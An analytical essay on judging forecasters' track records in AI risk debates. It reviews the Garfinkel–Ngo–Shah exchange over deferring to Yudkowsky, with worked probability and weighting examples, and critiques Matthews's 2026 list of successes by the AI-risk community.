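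One objection was that the world's survival shouldn't count against Yudkowsky's prediction of doom, because if he had been right, nobody would be left to notice. Someone replied with an example in which your friend Eli is 99% sure that the room contains a bomb with an even chance of going off each minute, and twelve hours pass quietly. Surely you should doubt him by then, because just ten quiet minutes lower the odds of a bomb from 99:1 to 99:1,024, a probability of about 9%. The objector conceded the point but still felt uneasy, because someone who predicts the end of the world can lose credit for the prediction but never gain any.

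Another commenter argued that one of these early forecasts was good. In 1999 Yudkowsky had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level. The commenter guessed that this implied about a 15% chance of it happening between 2025 and 2030, and that even his more thoughtful contemporaries would have said about 1%. If it does happen in those years, the likelihood ratio will be 15 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio will be only 0.99 / 0.85, or about 1.2 to 1, against him. The commenter reconstructed the 15% more than twenty years after the forecast, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a date that looks like a failure on its own may look different when compared with what other people believed at the time.

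### People who never make bold claims

AI researcher Richard Ngo raised what may be the most important objection. He commented on Garfinkel's post that if nobody could write such a post about some other researcher, this was almost entirely because that researcher had never made any big claims. He argued that in a new field, "a mixed track record is the price of entry".

Suppose a forecaster makes 20 predictions, each of which everyone else gives a 5% chance, and six come true. The other 14 fail, but everyone else would have expected only one success. An evaluator who counts only failures will prefer a colleague who published nothing, even though there is no evidence about that colleague's judgement.

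Ngo added that people differ in which opinion they state. One researcher may report the probability they reach from the arguments alone, and another may first adjust it because other clever people disagree. If the same reasoning leads both to 90% and most of their colleagues say 10%, the first will say 90% and the second might say 40%. The first will look overconfident, but someone who defers to the second is partly deferring to the colleagues, who may have deferred to somebody else.

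Other defenders pointed to Yudkowsky's influence. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that far more people take AI risk seriously now than when Yudkowsky began, and that this should count in his favour. Garfinkel replied with a hypothetical forecaster who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, but to nowhere near 50%. That forecaster would have moved opinion in the right direction but probably still been overconfident. Garfinkel also noted that people can be early simply because they are too confident before the evidence arrives.

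This reply is an effective argument against giving Yudkowsky credit for calibration. It is a much weaker argument against Ngo, who agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and wanted to credit him for something else.

### Calibration or original ideas?

Ngo thought that deferring to someone on large questions was mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, because there are so many possible ideas and so few people find the important ones. By that standard, he would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without their probabilities deserving unusual weight. His readers already took AI risk seriously, so they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

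Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Ngo's position suited people whose job was to find new ideas. People who have to make decisions now, such as funders choosing between AI and pandemic prevention, also need the probabilities.

Ngo doubted that many decisions were so sensitive. He imagined that Yudkowsky's probabilities on his biggest claims were twice as high as they should be, even where he said 90%. His scores would then be terrible. If he says 90% and the true chance is 45%, his expected Brier score is

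0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45,

compared with about 0.25 if he had said 45%. But Ngo thought that a grant in a field as uncertain as AI safety would seldom depend on a factor of two, because the other uncertainties are so much larger.

Shah replied that his views often differed from Yudkowsky's by far more than that. For example, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone does lasting good only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Shah had heard that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%, which would divide the value of preventing the pandemic by 10,000. Shah thought the chance was below 50%, which would divide it by less than two, so the two estimates of its value would differ by nearly four orders of magnitude.

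The 99.99% figure was second-hand, however, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%. Ngo thought the higher number applied only "without miracles", meaning if none of Yudkowsky's assumptions proved too pessimistic. At 95%, the value of pandemic prevention falls by a factor of 20 instead of 10,000. That is still a large difference from Shah, but most of the original gap comes from this one uncertain quotation.

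### Deferring to a discounted view

Ngo and Shah agreed that nobody should simply adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities. One response to his overconfidence is to give his views less weight than those of cautious, well-calibrated researchers. Ngo preferred to correct for the overconfidence and then give the corrected view substantial weight.

His example was an organisation set up to help Yudkowsky with his own research, whose value would depend mainly on whether he was right about a few key claims. Ngo supposed that Yudkowsky thought this 90% likely, that he himself thought it 10% likely, and that every other AI safety researcher agreed with him. Treating Yudkowsky as just another researcher leaves the estimate at roughly 0.1. Ngo's alternative was to halve Yudkowsky's 90%, give the result 30% of the weight, and leave the other 70% with everyone else:

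0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 ≈ 0.2.

The estimate doubles, which Ngo called "pretty low". It is easy to see how it changes with other weights:

| Weight given to Yudkowsky | After halving his 90% | Using his 90% as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.50 |

No entry could exceed 0.9, nine times the starting figure, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. Shah objected that this would make it impossible for any project to be much better than another. If one person thinks there is a 70% chance that the advocates of deworming children are right, and another says 50%, their probabilities differ by a factor of 1.4. They might still disagree enormously about how much good a dollar spent on deworming does compared with a dollar given directly to a poor family.

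Shah was right that Ngo's calculation leaves out how much is at stake if Yudkowsky is correct. Shah guessed, again from second-hand reports, that Yudkowsky believed he could reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, while the rest of the field could manage only 0.01 points. Suppose that on the ordinary view the rest of the field could achieve one point and the help for Yudkowsky only 0.1. Giving 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's view, with no discount, produces these averages:

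- Help for Yudkowsky: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 3.07 points.
- The rest of the field: 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 1 ≈ 0.70 points.

Deferring to Yudkowsky raises the value of helping him from a tenth to more than four times the value of helping the rest of the field. Helping him becomes the better option once his view gets more than about 8% of the weight. So, as Shah claimed, a modest amount of deference to someone can reverse a decision if that person makes very large claims about the value of one option.

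Shah's pandemic example gives a different result. If the chance that AI spares humanity is 0.5 on one view and 0.0001 on Yudkowsky's, giving his view 30% of the weight lowers the average only to 0.35. The average falls by orders of magnitude only if somebody defers to Yudkowsky completely. Shah suspected that some of Garfinkel's readers almost did, and for them the exact figure matters a great deal. For somebody who defers in part, Yudkowsky's claims about what would help have more influence than his pessimism, so they deserve more checking.

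By this point Ngo had stopped trying to average anyone's estimates. He proposed letting each worldview recommend what to do, then finding a compromise among the recommendations. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022), written a few weeks later, argues that deferring to other worldviews' advice avoids several problems with deferring to their probabilities. For example, a funder who gave Yudkowsky's worldview 20% of the weight could let it direct 20% of the budget. Shah thought this reasonable but pointed out that the weights would still matter, since cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the money.

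The dispute then turned to how to set the weights. Shah rated several kinds of evidence out of ten for how easy they are to evaluate and how closely they track the good that someone's future advice will do. Ngo gave his own figures for some of them.

| Evidence about a person | Ease (Shah) | Link to future good (Shah) | Link to future good (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
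| Coherence of their views | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Results of following their past advice | 1 | 7 | Not given |

All these ratings are guesses, but they show that the two men disagreed less about track records than first appeared. Shah accepted that being right about the direction mattered more than calibration, and that nobody should choose whom to trust by calculating Brier scores. They disagreed most about coherence. Ngo thought that a coherent view is easier to disprove as events unfold, so one that holds up deserves credit. Shah thought that nearly everyone worth considering as an expert is coherent enough, and that plenty of coherent views are wrong.

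Past advice would be the best evidence if anyone could measure its effects. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was an easy case because he had persuaded people to work on AI safety much earlier than they otherwise would have. Shah agreed that the effect was probably good but wondered how many machine-learning researchers had dismissed the subject because they found Yudkowsky off-putting, and how many people would have entered the field without him.

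### What Garfinkel changed his mind about

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a reflection under his article. He accepted that his main claim, about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, was "importantly under-supported". He had set Yudkowsky's failures against his long experience and early insights without explaining how to weigh them. He said he should have either defended the claim properly or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also thought he might drop the example about coherence arguments, because Shah and another commenter had suggested a more favourable reading of them.

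He also explained how he had found the examples, and said he regretted leaving that explanation out. A few years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He picked the cases that came to mind first. He realised that he couldn't show they were typical, and he didn't want to spend time on a full count, so he labelled them as cherry-picked.

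This account makes the list weaker evidence than one compiled by a search with fixed rules, since the impression that the examples supported had also guided their selection. A commenter also noticed that the only two clear failures came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career, so they couldn't show a pattern across it.

Garfinkel still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. This is plausible, and even several of Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion called him overconfident. Their agreement is better evidence than Garfinkel's list, because they knew Yudkowsky's work well and had no wish to make him look bad. Garfinkel also believed that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public, which is hard to dispute.

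### Matthews's list of successes

*The AI people have been right a lot* (Dylan Matthews, 2026) makes a similar argument in the other direction. Matthews attended a large effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015 and was surprised that most conversations were about AI risk. He wrote an article worrying that the movement was neglecting poor people and animals for a technology that didn't exist. He now thinks he was obviously wrong, and trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more".

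Matthews first cites three people he met there. Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic and more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks. Amanda Askell became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Matthews also cites Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's accurate forecasts for 2025, and a 2024 report in which Leopold Aschenbrenner expected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews says the actual figure is on track to reach $650–700 billion.

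Selection bias could explain much of this list. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he spoke to, and people who later became famous are easier to remember. Their careers are also an indirect measure of forecasting skill, because someone who helps build an important technology may succeed without having predicted its course. Matthews acknowledges that Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI safety full-time in 2015. All three people made roughly the same bet, that AI would soon matter enormously, so their successes should count as little more than one successful prediction.

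The forecasts need a fuller sample too. Cotra and Wildeford finished near the top of the AI Digest survey, but the participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on its benchmark questions than the rest. This suggests that the two may not be typical of people who expect AI soon, though it doesn't test Matthews's claim exactly, because expecting AI soon isn't the same as belonging to his community. Aschenbrenner's figure was too low, since the outcome Matthews expects is 25–35% higher. It counts as a success mainly because most people thought even $520 billion was wild, and Matthews gives no rival forecast to compare it with.

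The result also depends on who belongs to the community. Matthews cites the Extropians, a group of technological optimists from the 1990s, as an example of speculation about the future "going badly wrong". But according to a commenter on Garfinkel's post, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were arguing about the ethics of superintelligent AI on the Extropians' mailing list in 1998. Bostrom was also on the main panel at the 2015 conference. If the Extropians were an earlier form of the same community, its record includes their failures and Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast. The count leaves these out if it starts in 2015, and leaves out the successes if it stops in 2001.

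Matthews and Garfinkel also treat silence differently. In 2015, Matthews assumed that if AI were about to transform the world, financial institutions and insurers would be preparing and mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings. He now thinks these groups were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. Garfinkel, in his comparison, does not judge researchers who had published no forecasts. An evaluator has to apply one rule to both groups, and preferably find out what the quiet people believed.

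Matthews's central example still has some value as evidence. Suppose that in 2015 his community gave a 50% chance to AI becoming one of the world's most important industries by 2026, and mainstream experts gave 5%. The likelihood ratio would be ten in the community's favor, which is more than most short records of safe predictions can provide. But if ten small communities had each made a different prediction with a true chance of 5%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one came true, and a journalist would write about that one eleven years later. The prediction also concerned only AI's importance, and we don't yet know whether AI will prove as dangerous as many people at the conference feared.

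Matthews asks less of readers than his title might suggest. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, but in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. This is close to Ngo's view that a record like this should affect which ideas people examine more than it affects which numbers they adopt.

A fair test would begin with everyone who spoke at the 2015 conference and an equal number of speakers from a mainstream computer science conference that year. The evaluator would collect every dated statement either group had published about the next ten years, including those about nanotechnology, pandemics and the economy. Speakers who had made no predictions would stay on the list. Nobody seems to have done this for either group.
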